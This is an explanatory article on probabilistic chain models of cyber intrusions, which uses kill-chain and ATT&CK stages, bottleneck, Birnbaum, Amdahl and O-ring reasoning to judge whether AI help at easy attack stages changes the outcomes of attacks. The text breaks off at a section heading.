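# Chain models of cyber intrusions: does AI help at the easy stages change the outcome?

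## What is a chain model of an intrusion?

A cyber intrusion is an attack in which someone gets into a computer network without permission and does something there, such as copying files, locking them for ransom or shutting down machinery. Attackers usually have to find a way in, gain control of more of the network, reach their target and then make use of it, and a failure at any of these points can end the attempt. A chain model divides the attack into stages like these and counts it as a success only if every stage succeeds.

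Security teams use chain models to decide where to put their defences. More recently, people who study the risks of AI have used them to examine how AI help at one stage of an attack changes the chance that the whole attack works. AI systems can now do much of the work at many stages, though not equally well at each.

### One intrusion in four stages

Suppose that criminal groups make 1,000 attempts in a year to steal customer records from mid-sized companies. (The numbers are invented.) In 800 attempts, they get initial access, a foothold on some machine inside the company's network. An ordinary employee's account gives them only limited access, so they next need higher-level permissions, which they get in 400 of the 800. Then they have to move across the network to the server that holds the records, and only 40 attempts reach it. Getting the data out is fairly easy by comparison, and 36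 of the 40 succeed.

So 36 attempts in 1,000 succeed, or 3.6%. Multiplying the four success rates gives the same figure (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.036), because each rate applies only to the attempts that passed the stage before it. Averaging the rates would give about 0.58, which would wrongly suggest that most attempts succeed.

For an intrusion with n stages the general formula is

P = p1 × p2 × ... × pn

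where P is the chance of full success and each p is a conditional stage probability: the chance that a stage succeeds, given that all the earlier stages have succeeded. The word "conditional" matters a good deal, and a small example shows why. Take 200 companies, of which 100 are careless about security and 100 are careful. Attackers get into 90 of the careless ones and 10 of the careful ones, which is half of the 200. Once inside, they reach the valuable server in 80% of the careless networks and 20% of the careful ones. That makes 72 of the 90 and 2 of the 10, or 74 of the 100 networks they entered. The conditional probability of the second stage is therefore 0.74, and 0.5 × 0.74 = 0.37 agrees with the count of 74 companies in 200.

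Now suppose someone measures the second stage by itself, by placing a tester inside all 200 networks, and the tester reaches the server in half of them. That rate is correct for the 200 networks as a whole, but real attackers who get as far as the second stage are mostly inside careless companies. Multiplying the two stages' success rates, 0.5 by 0.5, therefore gives 0.25, which is about a third too low.

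The formula is exact as long as the probabilities are conditional in this way. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) use it in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* to compare the danger thresholds that AI companies have set for their models, and they point out that it is the chain rule of probability. The formula does not require the stages to be independent, or each stage to depend only on the one before. Engineers call this structure an AND-gate, because every part has to work. When any one of several routes is enough, as when an attacker can get in through either a deceptive email or a software flaw, the structure is an OR-gate and the probability is calculated differently.

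### From the kill chain to ATT&CK

The word "chain" comes from the US military. American targeting doctrine lists six steps for striking an enemy (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess), and officers call the sequence a kill chain because a deficiency at any step interrupts the whole process. *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (2011), by Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin of the defence contractor Lockheed Martin, applied the idea to computer networks. It focused on "advanced persistent threats", which are well-resourced groups that spend years trying to get into particular organisations. Antivirus software and patching had failed to keep these groups out. In this version of the chain, the intruder has to complete the steps and the defender tries to interrupt them.

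The intrusion kill chain has seven phases, in a fixed order. In reconnaissance, the attacker chooses and researches a target. In weaponization, the attacker packages malicious code in a form that can be sent, and in delivery, gets it to the target, for instance by email. The code runs in the exploitation phase, and installation gives the attacker a lasting presence. In command and control, the attacker sets up a channel for directing the compromised machine. The seventh phase, "actions on objectives", comes only after the other six and is usually the theft of data.

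Hutchins and colleagues claimed that "just one mitigation breaks the chain and thwarts the adversary". They did not attach probabilities to their phases, but the claim is easy to put in those terms. A defence that works every time sets one p to zero, which makes the product zero whatever the other probabilities are. Few defences are that good, and one that halves a stage's probability halves the product, which is worth having but still leaves the attack a chance of success.

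They also knew that these attackers try repeatedly, and they argued that defenders can take advantage of this because attackers who want to keep their costs down have to reuse tools. They illustrate this with three attempts over seven months. In December the defenders block the delivery of an attack and find inside it a new exploit for an undisclosed flaw. In March the attackers return with the same exploit but new packaging and a new delivery route, and they get past the defences at both of those phases. A mitigation at another phase still stops them. Hutchins and colleagues concluded that even a new exploit, a "major improvement" for the attacker, is fruitless if the defenders can recognise and block what the attacker reuses elsewhere in the chain. People now debate whether AI could similarly help an attacker a lot at one stage without changing the outcome.

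The other widely used framework is ATT&CK, maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. According to MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the project began in 2013 as a record of what advanced persistent threats do inside Windows business networks, and was first used in research on detecting intruders already inside. ATT&CK sorts behaviour into tactics (the attacker's goals at a given moment) and techniques (ways of reaching those goals). For example, a particular way of extracting account names and passwords from a machine is a technique that serves the tactic of stealing them.

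For several years ATT&CK had 14 tactics for business networks, and the risk models published in 2025 use that number. MITRE split the Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment in its *Updates* for April 2026, so the *Updates* for October 2026 list 15 tactics. MITRE describes them roughly as follows.

| Tactic | What the attacker is trying to do |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Gather information for planning |
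| Resource Development | Set up resources to support the operation |
| Initial Access | Get into the network |
| Execution | Run malicious code |
| Persistence | Keep the foothold |
| Privilege Escalation | Gain higher-level permissions |
| Stealth | Hide by passing for normal activity |
| Defense Impairment | Break security tools so that defenders cannot see or trust what is happening |
| Credential Access | Steal account names and passwords |
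| Discovery | Learn how the environment is laid out |
| Lateral Movement | Move through the environment |
| Collection | Gather the data of interest |
| Command and Control | Communicate with compromised systems |
| Exfiltration | Steal the data |
| Impact | Manipulate, interrupt or destroy systems and data |

This table is an unordered catalogue of tactics, and a single intrusion may not include all of them. MITRE contrasts it with the kill chain on both points. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of cyberattacks on top of ATT&CK. They add that an attacker may use the same tactic several times in one operation. For example, an intruder may have to repeat lateral movement through several machines to reach the right one.

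To build a chain from the catalogue, a modeller has to decide which tactics a given kind of attack requires. Their order matters little, because the chain rule holds for any ordering of the stages as long as each probability is conditional on the stages already counted. Repeated tactics are harder to model. Murray and colleagues treat all uses of a tactic within one attack as a single stage with a single probability. They acknowledge that this loses some accuracy, because a method that has worked once is more likely to work again. They also assume that each tactic either succeeds or fails, so the model can't represent partial successes such as a partial theft of data.

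### The chain inside a risk estimate

The chance that an attempt succeeds is only part of what a government or an AI company wants to know. A rare attack with a high success rate may do less damage in a year than a common one that nearly always fails. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, a companion to the cyber paper, therefore start from a formula that is standard in other industries: risk is how often someone sets a sequence of events going, times the probability that the whole sequence occurs, times the harm that results. For deliberate attacks they split the frequency in two, which gives four factors:

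expected harm per year = actors × attempts per actor × probability of success × harm per success

The chain model gives the third factor, the probability that an attempt succeeds. If the 1,000 attempts in the invented example came from 50 groups making 20 attempts each per year, and each successful theft cost its victim $200,000, the expected harm would be 50 × 20 × 0.036 × $200,000, or $7.2 million a year.

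The frequency is split because AI could affect its two parts differently. It might draw in people who would never have tried before, or it might let existing groups work faster. Whether a step counts toward frequency or success is partly a modelling choice, though. In some of the cyber models, the preparatory tactics, Reconnaissance and Resource Development, have a success probability of 100%, on the reasoning that an attacker who fails at them never launches an attack. In those models, AI help with preparation would increase the number of attempts, and the chain itself might not change.

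### Uplift, and two kinds of bottleneck

Uplift is the change that access to AI makes to an attacker's chance of success, number of attempts or harm done. The baseline is the same set of estimates for attackers who get no useful help from AI. One common measure of uplift, efficacy uplift, is the probability that an attack succeeds with AI divided by the probability that it succeeds without it. Another, volume uplift, is the number of attacks attempted with AI divided by the number attempted without it. If AI raised the success rate in the example from 3.6% to 7.2%, the efficacy uplift would be 2. If attempts also rose from 1,000 to 3,000, the volume uplift would be 3. With the same harm per success, the expected damage would grow sixfold, to $43.2 million. Murray and colleagues also track "target uplift", the ability to go after larger and better defended victims, which can increase the harm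 from each success.

People use "bottleneck" in at least two senses. A probability bottleneck is the stage with the lowest conditional probability of success. In the invented intrusion, it is the move to the server, which has a probability of 0.1. A capacity bottleneck is the stage that limits how many attacks the attackers can complete in a given time, however reliably each one succeeds. Suppose that selling a set of stolen records takes a skilled person a week and a half. With one such person, the groups can sell about 36 sets a year, so selling is their capacity bottleneck even if it almost never fails.

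*Constraint Migration* (2026), a formal treatment of AI in cybersecurity, models a pipeline as an ordered set of stages, each with its own processing capacity. The throughput of the whole pipeline is the smallest of those capacities, so the calculation uses a minimum instead of a product. The most common example of a bottleneck is human labour. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that full automation would remove the bottleneck of human involvement and might let attackers operate at much greater scale. This claim is about capacity, and it would hold even if automated attacks succeeded no more often than attacks by people.

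Some authors use a definition that falls between the two. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) defines a bottleneck as a stage that presents significant hurdles to the attacker, judged by the time, effort and knowledge they demand. Such a stage may be one where attackers often fail, or one that they complete reliably but slowly. The choice of definition also matters outside research, because under OpenAI's safety framework, as Anterola and colleagues quote it, a model can reach the "High" level of cyber risk if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations".

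### The dispute

Some researchers think that AI help at one stage mostly does not matter if the attacker was not stuck there. The Golden Gate Institute's *Attack Chain Analyses* concludes that an advance in AI will significantly raise the rate of attacks if it assists with all the rate-limiting steps, if nothing such as the threat of retaliation pushes the rate back down, and if it does not help defenders equally. A second essay from the institute, *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium*, argues that automating one capability might not lead to many more successful attacks, because something else may be holding the attackers back. Rodriguez and colleagues use similar reasoning in their testing programme. They test AI models on the bottleneck stages to identify capability gains that would meaningfully change how attackers carry out and scale their attacks.

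Others expect AI help at almost any point to affect the outcome. Murray and colleagues found that none of the four factors in their models played the key role in the estimated uplift. AI contributed through the number of actors, the number of attempts, the probability of success and the damage per attack, in a mix that varied by scenario. These results rest on estimates by human experts and by language models standing in for experts, and Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The general position does not depend on those numbers, because raising any factor in a product raises the result unless another factor is zero.

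Part of the disagreement comes from the two kinds of bottleneck. Suppose AI raised the probability of initial access in the invented example from 0.8 to 1 and changed nothing else. Out of 1,000 attempts, 45 would succeed instead of 36, a gain of a quarter from help at an already easy stage. But if the groups can still sell only 36 sets of records a year, the extra nine thefts bring them no more money.

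## When does help at an easy stage leave the outcome unchanged?

In the invented example, thefts increase because the probabilities of the stages multiply, but income stays the same because capacity is limited. Stages can also combine in at least two other ways, through shared skill and through time, and the value of help at an easy stage also differs for each.

### Multiplying the stages

If a chain has four stages with conditional probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.02, an attempt succeeds about 1.5% of the time. If AI multiplies any one of these probabilities by some factor, the overall chance of success grows by the same factor. Raising one of the 0.9s to 0.99 helps the attacker as much as raising 0.02 to 0.022, since either change increases the chance of success by a tenth. This is true of every phase in a product, so it doesn't distinguish lateral movement and exfiltration, which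 Anterola and colleagues mark as bottleneck phases where AI uplift "propagates multiplicatively through the product".

The hard stage has more room to improve than the easy ones. No probability can exceed 1, so improving a stage that now succeeds with probability p can multiply overall success by at most 1/p. This limit, the stage's headroom, is about 1.05 for the stage at 0.95, 1.11 for each stage at 0.9, and 50 for the stage at 0.02. Raising the first three stages to 1 multiplies overall success by only 1.3, from 1.5% to 2%. Doubling the last stage to 0.04 raises it to 3.1%.

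Help at an easy stage has exactly no effect on the chance of success only if that stage was already certain to succeed or some other stage is impossible. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the American think tank CSIS, gives an example of the second case. An AI model may explain uranium enrichment to someone who has no centrifuges or fissile material. That person's chance of success stays at zero however good the explanation is.

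All this assumes that help at one stage doesn't change the conditional probabilities at the others, but it may. In the earlier example of careless and careful companies, attackers entered half of the 200 networks, so the entry stage had a headroom of 2. If AI got them into all 200, they would reach the valuable server in 80 careless companies and 20 careful ones, for a total of 100, up from 74. The gain is a factor of 1.35 instead of 2, because most of the newly entered networks belong to careful companies.

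Economists call the multiplying model O-ring production, after a 1993 paper by Michael Kremer in which the failure of any one step ruins the product. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes the economist David Autor on a consequence of this model, which is that making one link more reliable increases the value of improving all the others. In the four-stage chain, doubling the success rate of the last stage adds 1.5 percentage points to overall success as things stand, but 2 points if the first three stages are already perfect. So help at the easy stages that achieves little today still makes a later advance at the hard stage somewhat more valuable.

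### Birnbaum's importance measure

Reliability engineers have a standard way of deciding which component of a system to improve. Rausand, in *Component Importance*, a set of lecture slides, explains the measure that the Hungarian-American professor Z. W. Birnbaum proposed in 1969. A component's importance is the rate at which the reliability of the whole system changes as that component's reliability changes, with everything else held constant:

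importance of stage i = ∂P/∂pi

For a chain, differentiating P with respect to one stage's p_i gives the product of all the other stages' probabilities, which equals P divided by p_i. Since P is the same for every stage, the stage with the smallest p_i has the greatest importance. Rausand also defines importance, equivalently, as the system's reliability when the component certainly works minus its reliability when the component certainly fails. A chain with a failed stage has a reliability of zero, so a stage's importance is the success rate the attack would have if that stage never failed.

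| Stage's probability | Headroom (1/p) | Birnbaum importance (P/p) | Overall success if the stage gains one percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.05 | 0.016 | 1.56% |
| 0.9 (each of two) | 1.11 | 0.017 | 1.56% |
| 0.02 | 50 | 0.77 | 2.31% |

This ranking is consistent with the result that equal proportional gains have equal effects, because one percentage point is a gain of about 1% for the stage at 0.95 and of 50% for the stage at 0.02. *Cyber Resilience in Next-Generation Networks* (2025) applies Birnbaum's measure to the parts of a network that an attacker might compromise, and suggests combining each part's importance with its current risk. Doing this for a chain by multiplying P/p by p gives P for every stage, so the stages no longer differ in rank.

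You can't tell from the mathematics whether AI tends to add equal points or equal proportions, because that depends on what AI can do. A stage may have a low probability because it is hard to improve. Rausand distinguishes between a component's "improvement potential", the gain from making it perfect, and its credible improvement potential, the gain from bringing it up to the best level anyone can actually achieve. Headroom is improvement potential expressed as a ratio. For AI, credible improvement potential is probably the better guide. If the best available model could raise the last stage only from 0.02 to 0.021, the attacker would gain more from using it to raise another stage from 0.9 to 0.99.

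The ranking also reverses when an attacker has alternative routes. Suppose an attacker can get in through a deceptive email with probability 0.7 or through a software flaw with probability 0.2, independently, and needs only one of them to work. The combined chance is 0.76. Adding ten percentage points to the email route raises it to 0.84, while adding them to the flaw raises it only to 0.79. Rausand shows that, for any set of components in parallel, improving the strongest one helps the most. A modeller who lumps several routes into one stage can therefore miss that AI help with the attacker's best route raises the chance of getting in more than the same help with a poor one.

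Birnbaum's measure requires the components to be independent, and Rausand warns against using the derivative when they are not. He also recommends the measure for deciding where to look for better data. In the four-stage chain, mistaking 0.9 for 0.95 changes the answer by about 6%, while mistaking 0.02 for 0.04 doubles it. Most of the effort in estimating such a chain is therefore best spent on the number that is hardest to know.

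### When the weakest stage decides

Now suppose that a single quality, such as skill, decides the result at every stage. Imagine 100 groups ranked by skill. The best 95 can pass the first stage, the best 90 can pass the second and third, and only the best two can pass the last. Those two can also pass the earlier stages, so the overall success rate is 2%, the same as the lowest pass rate of the four stages. If AI gets all 100 groups through the first three stages, still only those two succeed.

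The chain rule still holds here. Before the help, 90 groups reached the last stage and 2 passed it. After the help, 100 reach it and 2 pass. The conditional probability of passing the last stage falls by just enough to cancel the gain at the earlier stages.

Help at the last stage changes the outcome until another stage lets the fewest groups through. If AI lets 50 groups through the last stage, 50 succeed. If it lets 95 through, only 90 succeed, because the second and third stages stop the rest. Help at those two stages, which made no difference before, would now let more groups succeed.

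Economic models of automation often use a softer version of this idea. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) treats the tasks in an economy as weak links, so even if every other task had infinite output, total output would only equal that of the scarcest task. With finite amounts, the total is lower, and more of an abundant task raises it a little. The size of the gain depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how well one task can make up for a lack of another. If the elasticity is one half, two tasks with outputs of 100 and 5 combine to give 4.76. Doubling the abundant task raises the total to 4.88, and no amount of that task can raise it above 5, but doubling the scarce task raises it to 9.09. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s,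 but its owner is not 100 million times more productive.

### Capacity and time

As an example of a capacity bottleneck, suppose a team gets 100 footholds a week but has the people to exploit only five. If AI doubles the supply to 200, the team still exploits only five, though it might choose better ones.

*Constraint Migration* proves the general rule that throughput rises if and only if every one of the original bottlenecks improves. If the team can also sell only five victims' data a week, speeding up only exploitation or only selling leaves throughput unchanged. Raising both to 1,000 a week increases throughput to 100, where the supply of footholds becomes the limit. The paper also proves that when some stages cannot be sped up, such as a decision that a human has to make, throughput can never exceed the smallest capacity among those stages, and enough improvement elsewhere will bring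 it up to that limit. If one person has to negotiate every ransom and can manage 20 a week, AI help at the other stages can raise throughput to at most 20 attacks a week.

In the capacity model, each stage has its own workers. When one person carries out the whole attack, time saved on easy work can go to hard work, and Amdahl's law applies. Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, was arguing against colleagues who expected great gains from running many processors in parallel. About 40% of executed instructions managed data, and this work seemed to be sequential, so extra processors could not share it. He thought engineers might halve this overhead but were very unlikely to cut it to a third. The remaining overhead would therefore limit the speedup to five to seven times, and he concluded that effort spent on parallel processing "is wasted" unless sequential processing improves by nearly as much.

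His paper has no equations, but later writers put the argument as a formula. If help makes a fraction f of the work k times faster, then

speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

Suppose the hard stage takes 80% of an attacker's time and the easy stages take the other 20%, so f is 0.2. Making the easy stages ten times faster makes the whole attack 1.22 times as fast, and making them instant makes it 1.25 times as fast. Doubling the speed of the hard stage instead makes the attack 1.67 times as fast.

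An attack might take 10 hours of easy work and 40 hours of hard work. Someone who works 2,000 hours a year can carry out 40 such attacks, or 50 if the easy part becomes instant. But if two specialists divide the work, the one who does the hard part can already complete 50 a year, so automating the easy part adds no attacks.

Time saved on the easy stages can also improve the quality of the remaining work. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) model a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among many tasks whose qualities multiply. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend more time on the others. For an intruder, this would mean that help with the easy stages raises the probability of success at the hard one, an effect the simple product calculation leaves out. In this model, automation can also come in jumps even while the machines improve smoothly, because automating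 several tasks may be worthwhile only if they are automated together. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) contains a similar result for tasks in sequence. The benefit of automating a step depends on whether AI can also take over its neighbours, and it appears only when AI is good enough to make automating the longer run of steps worthwhile. Both papers model ordinary work, so applying them to criminals is an extrapolation, but they suggest that a small measured effect from help at one easy stage may be a poor guide to the effect of AI that can do several in a row.

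Amdahl's law also assumes that the amount of work stays fixed. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, objected that people with a more powerful computer generally take on a bigger problem. His group at Sandia National Laboratories ran three programs with sequential fractions of 0.4% to 0.8% on 1,024 processors. Amdahl's formula allows speedups of roughly 110 to 200 for those fractions. When the problems grew with the machine, the group measured speedups of 1,016 to 1,021.

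The objection applies to attacks only if the hard work doesn't grow with the number of victims. Suppose a group spends 80 hours building a tool and then one hour on each of 20 victims. If AI makes the work on each victim 100 times faster, the group can reach 2,000 victims in the same 100 hours. But if every victim needs 80 hours of skilled work, Amdahl's limit still applies, and speeding up the remaining hour barely increases the number of victims the group can reach.

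| Model | What sets the outcome | Most that perfecting the easy stages can do |
|---|---|---|
| Product | All stage probabilities multiplied together | Multiply success by the easy stages' combined headroom (1.3 in the four-stage chain) |
| Weakest link | The lowest stage probability | Nothing, until the lowest stage improves |
| Capacity | The smallest stage capacity | Nothing, until every bottleneck improves |
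| Time | The sum of the stage times | Multiply speed by 1 divided by the hard stage's share of the time (1.25 if that is 80%) |

More than one of these can apply to the same group. For example, a team might exploit five footholds a week, each with a 2% chance of leading to anything. The capacity model then determines how many attempts the team makes, and the product determines how many of them work.

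### The Golden Gate Institute's argument about attack rates

The Golden Gate Institute makes the best-developed case for discounting AI help at the easy stages. It is essentially a capacity argument, with the reactions of victims and governments added. The case is part of *AI and Cybersecurity*, a report the institute wrote with Carey Nachenberg and a panel of cybersecurity experts and describes as an early, partial draft. The institute has published two of its five planned analyses of particular kinds of attack.

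The institute reasons that if attackers carry out 1,000 attacks of some kind each week, something must be keeping them from carrying out 2,000. It calls whatever does so a dampener. One kind is decreasing marginal returns, where a task gets harder the more of it attackers do. For example, someone who sends targeted scam emails to a company's staff soon runs out of employees whose online profiles contain anything useful. When returns fall steeply at a step, the institute calls that step rate-limiting. The other kind is a thermostatic effect, where the volume of attacks provokes a reaction that makes further attacks harder or less attractive. If one recipient reports a scam email, for instance, the administrator may block the rest. Fear of retaliation can work in the same way, and the institute mentions a ransomware gang that apologised after an affiliate attacked a children's hospital. One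 panel member described a cycle in which criminals rush to use a cheap new exploit and attacks spike for a couple of weeks, until the gangs have "used up" the vulnerable victims.

The institute bases its three conditions for a significant rise in the rate of attacks on these dampeners. If AI assists with only some of the rate-limiting steps, the others still hold the rate down, and even if it assists with all of them, a thermostatic effect may intervene. Defenders may also gain as much as attackers, for instance if developers use a tool for finding software flaws before they release their products. The institute states the three conditions as sufficient, but its reasoning implies that they are close to necessary. Automating a step that attackers already find cheap and easy to scale will therefore have little impact. One panellist said that state-backed groups can already attack infrastructure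 successfully and cheaply without AI, and that a lack of intelligence about the target usually limits them.

The word "significantly" matters here because decreasing returns are not a hard limit, and the institute accepts that an advance will generally have some effect. It also lists capabilities that improve the quality of attacks among the most dangerous, since a higher chance of success helps the attacker without the extra volume that provokes a reaction. The three conditions therefore apply to the number of attacks, and an advance could meet none of them and still raise the harm by making each attempt more likely to work.

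To apply the argument, the institute went through the steps of each kind of attack and judged which were bottlenecks and what level of AI would ease them. It used GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, as the lowest level. Above that it placed "agentic AI", which can carry out a long series of actions fairly reliably in a messy environment, and then AGI (artificial general intelligence), which is at least as capable as a typical human expert at most commonplace tasks. "Tuned" means that someone has given the system extra training for the task. Its judgements for targeted phishing, in which attackers tailor deceptive messages to each victim, were roughly these:

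| Step | Bottleneck? | AI expected to help |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up infrastructure | No | – |
| Identifying targets | Yes | Agentic AI |
| Deceiving the victim | Yes | GPT-4 level for one message, GPT-4 level or agentic AI for a conversation |
| Initial compromise | No | – |
| Command and control | No | – |
| Lateral movement | Yes | Tuned agentic AI in part, AGI fully |
| Privilege escalation | Yes | Tuned agentic AI in part, AGI fully |
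| Finding and extracting assets | Yes | Agentic AI in part, AGI fully |
| Making money from the attack | Depends | Agentic AI for transfers, AGI for negotiated sales |

On this view, a chatbot that writes a perfect scam email removes only one of five bottlenecks, so attacks that need all five steps would hardly become more common. But a fraudster who only wants to talk someone into sending money can skip lateral movement and privilege escalation. The institute therefore expected mass scams to increase once agentic AI arrived, and attacks that spread through a company's systems to increase only after further advances. It expected little growth in personal scams against a few rich victims, even though AI agents could remove the bottlenecks there too, because AI can't increase the number of such victims.

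The other analysis concerns denial-of-service attacks, which knock a website offline by flooding it with traffic from many hijacked computers. The institute forecast only marginal growth in crude floods of data, because they depend on a supply of easily hijacked machines and of profitable, unprotected targets, and AI would not strongly affect either. It forecast an increase in floods that imitate real users, for instance by filling in forms. These take work that differs for each website, and GPT-4-level models could already help with that bottleneck. Whether a step is a bottleneck can also depend on the attacker's goal. The institute judged that finding targets is a bottleneck for attacks on many small organisations but not for attacks on a few large ones.

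These are expert judgements, not measurements, and the institute says that Google DeepMind's analysis of attack chains is far more comprehensive and rests on much more real-world data. The forecasts are also dated. In *AI Capability Levels*, the institute wrote that as of May 2025 no agentic AI was good enough to have a major impact on cybersecurity. By that November, the AI company Anthropic had disrupted an espionage campaign in which the attackers used an AI agent to orchestrate their techniques. The number of techniques was comparable to that of medium-risk attackers, but the campaign stood out for how the agent coordinated them, and the institute's tables have no row for coordination. In July 2026, Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* reported that agents built by the security company Armadin had beaten every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, with extra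 training and human expertise.

The three conditions don't depend on a date, so they can still apply after the forecasts have expired. In *Exploits don't cause cyberattacks*, Saxe reasons similarly about newer models. He argues that if a growing ability to find software flaws automatically produced a matching growth in attacks, cheap and convincing chatbots should already have produced a surge in scams. This is a fair challenge to simple extrapolation, although the surge could be late or uncounted.

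### When the claim is true, nearly true or false

Help at an easy stage makes no difference at all to the outcome when another stage is impossible, when one underlying quality decides success at every stage and the attacker lacks it, or when AI leaves a capacity limit in place. The capacity case also requires that the attacker can't move people from the easy work to the hard work or use the surplus in some other way.

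Help at the easy stages leaves the outcome almost unchanged when probabilities multiply and the easy stages are few and already close to certain, or when the hard stage takes up most of the time. The number of easy stages matters because small gains compound. In a chain of 14 stages, 13 of which have a success probability of 0.9, perfecting any one of the 13 raises the overall success rate by only 11%, but perfecting all of them nearly quadruples it. Even a small change may still matter to someone estimating damage. An increase by a factor of 1.3 would have raised the yearly harm in the earlier example from $7.2 million to $9.4 million.

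Help at an easy stage does change the outcome when the stage is easy only for some attackers. CSIS notes that the same AI model creates very different levels of risk when used by a novice, a trained expert or a state programme, because they begin with different abilities. Suppose that a novice passes each of the first three stages in the four-stage chain with a probability of 0.3, and an expert passes them with probabilities of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.9. AI that raises the novice to the expert's level at those stages, but doesn't help at the last one, multiplies the novice's chance of success by more than 28.

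## How can help at easy stages matter after all?

The four models hold most of an attack fixed while one stage gets easier, but real attackers can respond. They may attack more often, give their best people different work, pick other victims or find another way in, and people who have never attacked anyone may start. Any of these responses can increase the number of successful attacks even if AI never helps with the hardest stage, though each would have no effect under some conditions.

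### More attempts from the same people

If attackers make N attempts in a year and each succeeds with probability P, they can expect N × P successes. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − P)^N

Even a stage that nearly always succeeds takes the attacker time, so AI can raise N by speeding it up.

Murray and colleagues estimated how long an attempt takes for one of their nine models, in which a gang of about ten people attacks companies with 75 to 250 employees. The gang is an "affiliate", which means that it uses ransomware from a larger criminal operator in return for a share of the ransoms. By their estimate, half of the gang's attempts fail after one day of work, a quarter fail after five days, and a quarter run for ten days and may succeed. The average effort per attempt is therefore

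0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 5 + 0.25 × 10 = 4.25 person-days

Suppose AI cuts the five days to three and the ten days to five but makes no stage more likely to succeed. The average attempt then takes 2.5 person-days, so the same people can make 1.7 times as many attempts. In the model, an attempt has a 6.4% chance of technical success, meaning the gang steals and encrypts the data, whether or not the victim pays. Each success would therefore take about 39 person-days instead of 66. A gang that makes 13 attempts a month has a 58% chance of at least one success that month, and one that makes 22 has a 77% chance. Over a year, both gangs are almost certain to succeed at least once, so the expected number of successes is a more useful measure for them. The chance of at least one success matters more for rare attacks that could do enormous damage, such as an attack on a power grid.

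Help in getting past the first obstacle benefits this gang only a little. If only a quarter of attempts now fail on the first day, and the rest divide evenly between five-day failures and ten-day runs, the share that run to the end rises by half, from 25% to 37.5%. But the average attempt now takes 5.9 person-days, so the gang makes fewer of them. With 30 person-days of work available each week, the number that run to the end rises from about 1.8 a week to 1.9. Early failures use little labour, so a group that is short of labour gains little by turning them into longer ones.

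Coordination, rather than labour, may limit the number of attempts, though. In the model, six members of the gang do the day-to-day attacking. At roughly five person-days per attempt, they could make six attempts a week. Murray and colleagues doubted that such a small group could manage that many, partly because some members would have to wait for others to finish, so they halved the figure to three. If coordination is the limit and AI doesn't ease it, saving time on the technical work won't produce more attempts.

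Attackers may also not want to attack more often. In a workshop on this model, cybersecurity experts said the technical work took the most time and thought AI could reduce it drastically. But some questioned whether gangs would make many more attempts, because that might be too risky and attract attention. Language models standing in for experts raised similar concerns about detection and infrastructure. The number of attempts per group did not account for the largest part of the change in any of the nine scenarios.

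A shortage of victims is a weaker objection for this kind of attack, since there are tens of millions of small and medium-sized businesses and many are slow to fix known flaws. Getting paid may be harder, because only about 30% of victims pay. But most of the harm in the model doesn't depend on payment. Recovery costs the victim about $650,000 per successful attack, while the expected ransom, counting victims who don't pay, is $165,000.

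### Moving skilled people to the hard stage

A group can use the time it saves to put better people on the hard work instead of making more attempts. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) gives a reason to expect a large benefit from this. It defines a worker's skill at a task as the share of the product's value that survives, on average, when that worker performs it. A skill of 0.95 could mean a 95% chance of perfect work and a 5% chance of ruining the product. Skills at different tasks multiply like the probabilities in a chain, and extra workers can't make up for a lack of skill, as in the paper's example of two mediocre chefs who can't replace a good one.

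Improving one link raises the value of improving the others, so firms with good workers gain the most from hiring another good one. Ransomware crime may show some similar sorting by skill. According to the workshop discussion that Murray and colleagues summarise, ransomware operators buy access to companies' networks and pass it to affiliates, giving the better defended targets to the better affiliates.

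Kremer also considers work done in sequence, where a mistake destroys all the earlier work and the best workers end up at the later stages. Suppose there are two stages and two workers, one who succeeds 90% of the time and one who succeeds 50% of the time. Of 100 products started, 45 survive both stages whichever worker goes first. But the workers perform 190 tasks if the better one goes first, because 90 products reach the second stage, and only 150 if the better one goes second, because only 50 do. An intruder's skill is similarly worth more late in an attack, when a mistake wastes days of work, than at the start.

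Suppose a crew attacks networks with the four-stage chain used earlier, where the first three stages succeed 95%, 90% and 90% of the time. The crew's expert succeeds at the last stage 10% of the time, and a less skilled member succeeds 2% of the time. Because the expert spends half the week on the easy stages, the two split the last-stage attempts evenly, and the average success rate at that stage is 6%. If AI takes over the easy stages and does them no better than the crew did, the expert can handle all the last-stage attempts. The last stage then succeeds 10% of the time, and overall success rises from 4.6% to 7.7%.

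Gans and Goldfarb add that partial automation can raise a worker's income by making the remaining bottleneck tasks more valuable. If this carries over to crime, AI that handled the easy stages might raise skilled intruders' pay, which would give others a reason to learn the hard stages. This is a guess, and there is little data on that labour market.

None of this works if the people who did the easy stages can't do the hard ones. In *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation might affect the whole economy, how much the remaining tasks hold back growth depends largely on how fast labour can move to them and on the elasticity of substitution. The basic version assumes that people can move at once, and slower movement makes the bottleneck worse. Someone who has spent years writing scam emails can't immediately take over an intrusion into a guarded network. If a crew already buys its access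 from a specialist, automating that work frees only the specialist's time, because the crew's own expert wasn't doing it.

The expert may also stay busy if AI takes over only scattered steps and somebody has to prepare and check each one. In ordinary workplaces, AI is more likely to do a step when it also does the neighbouring ones, as the model in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* predicts.

### Better information about the target

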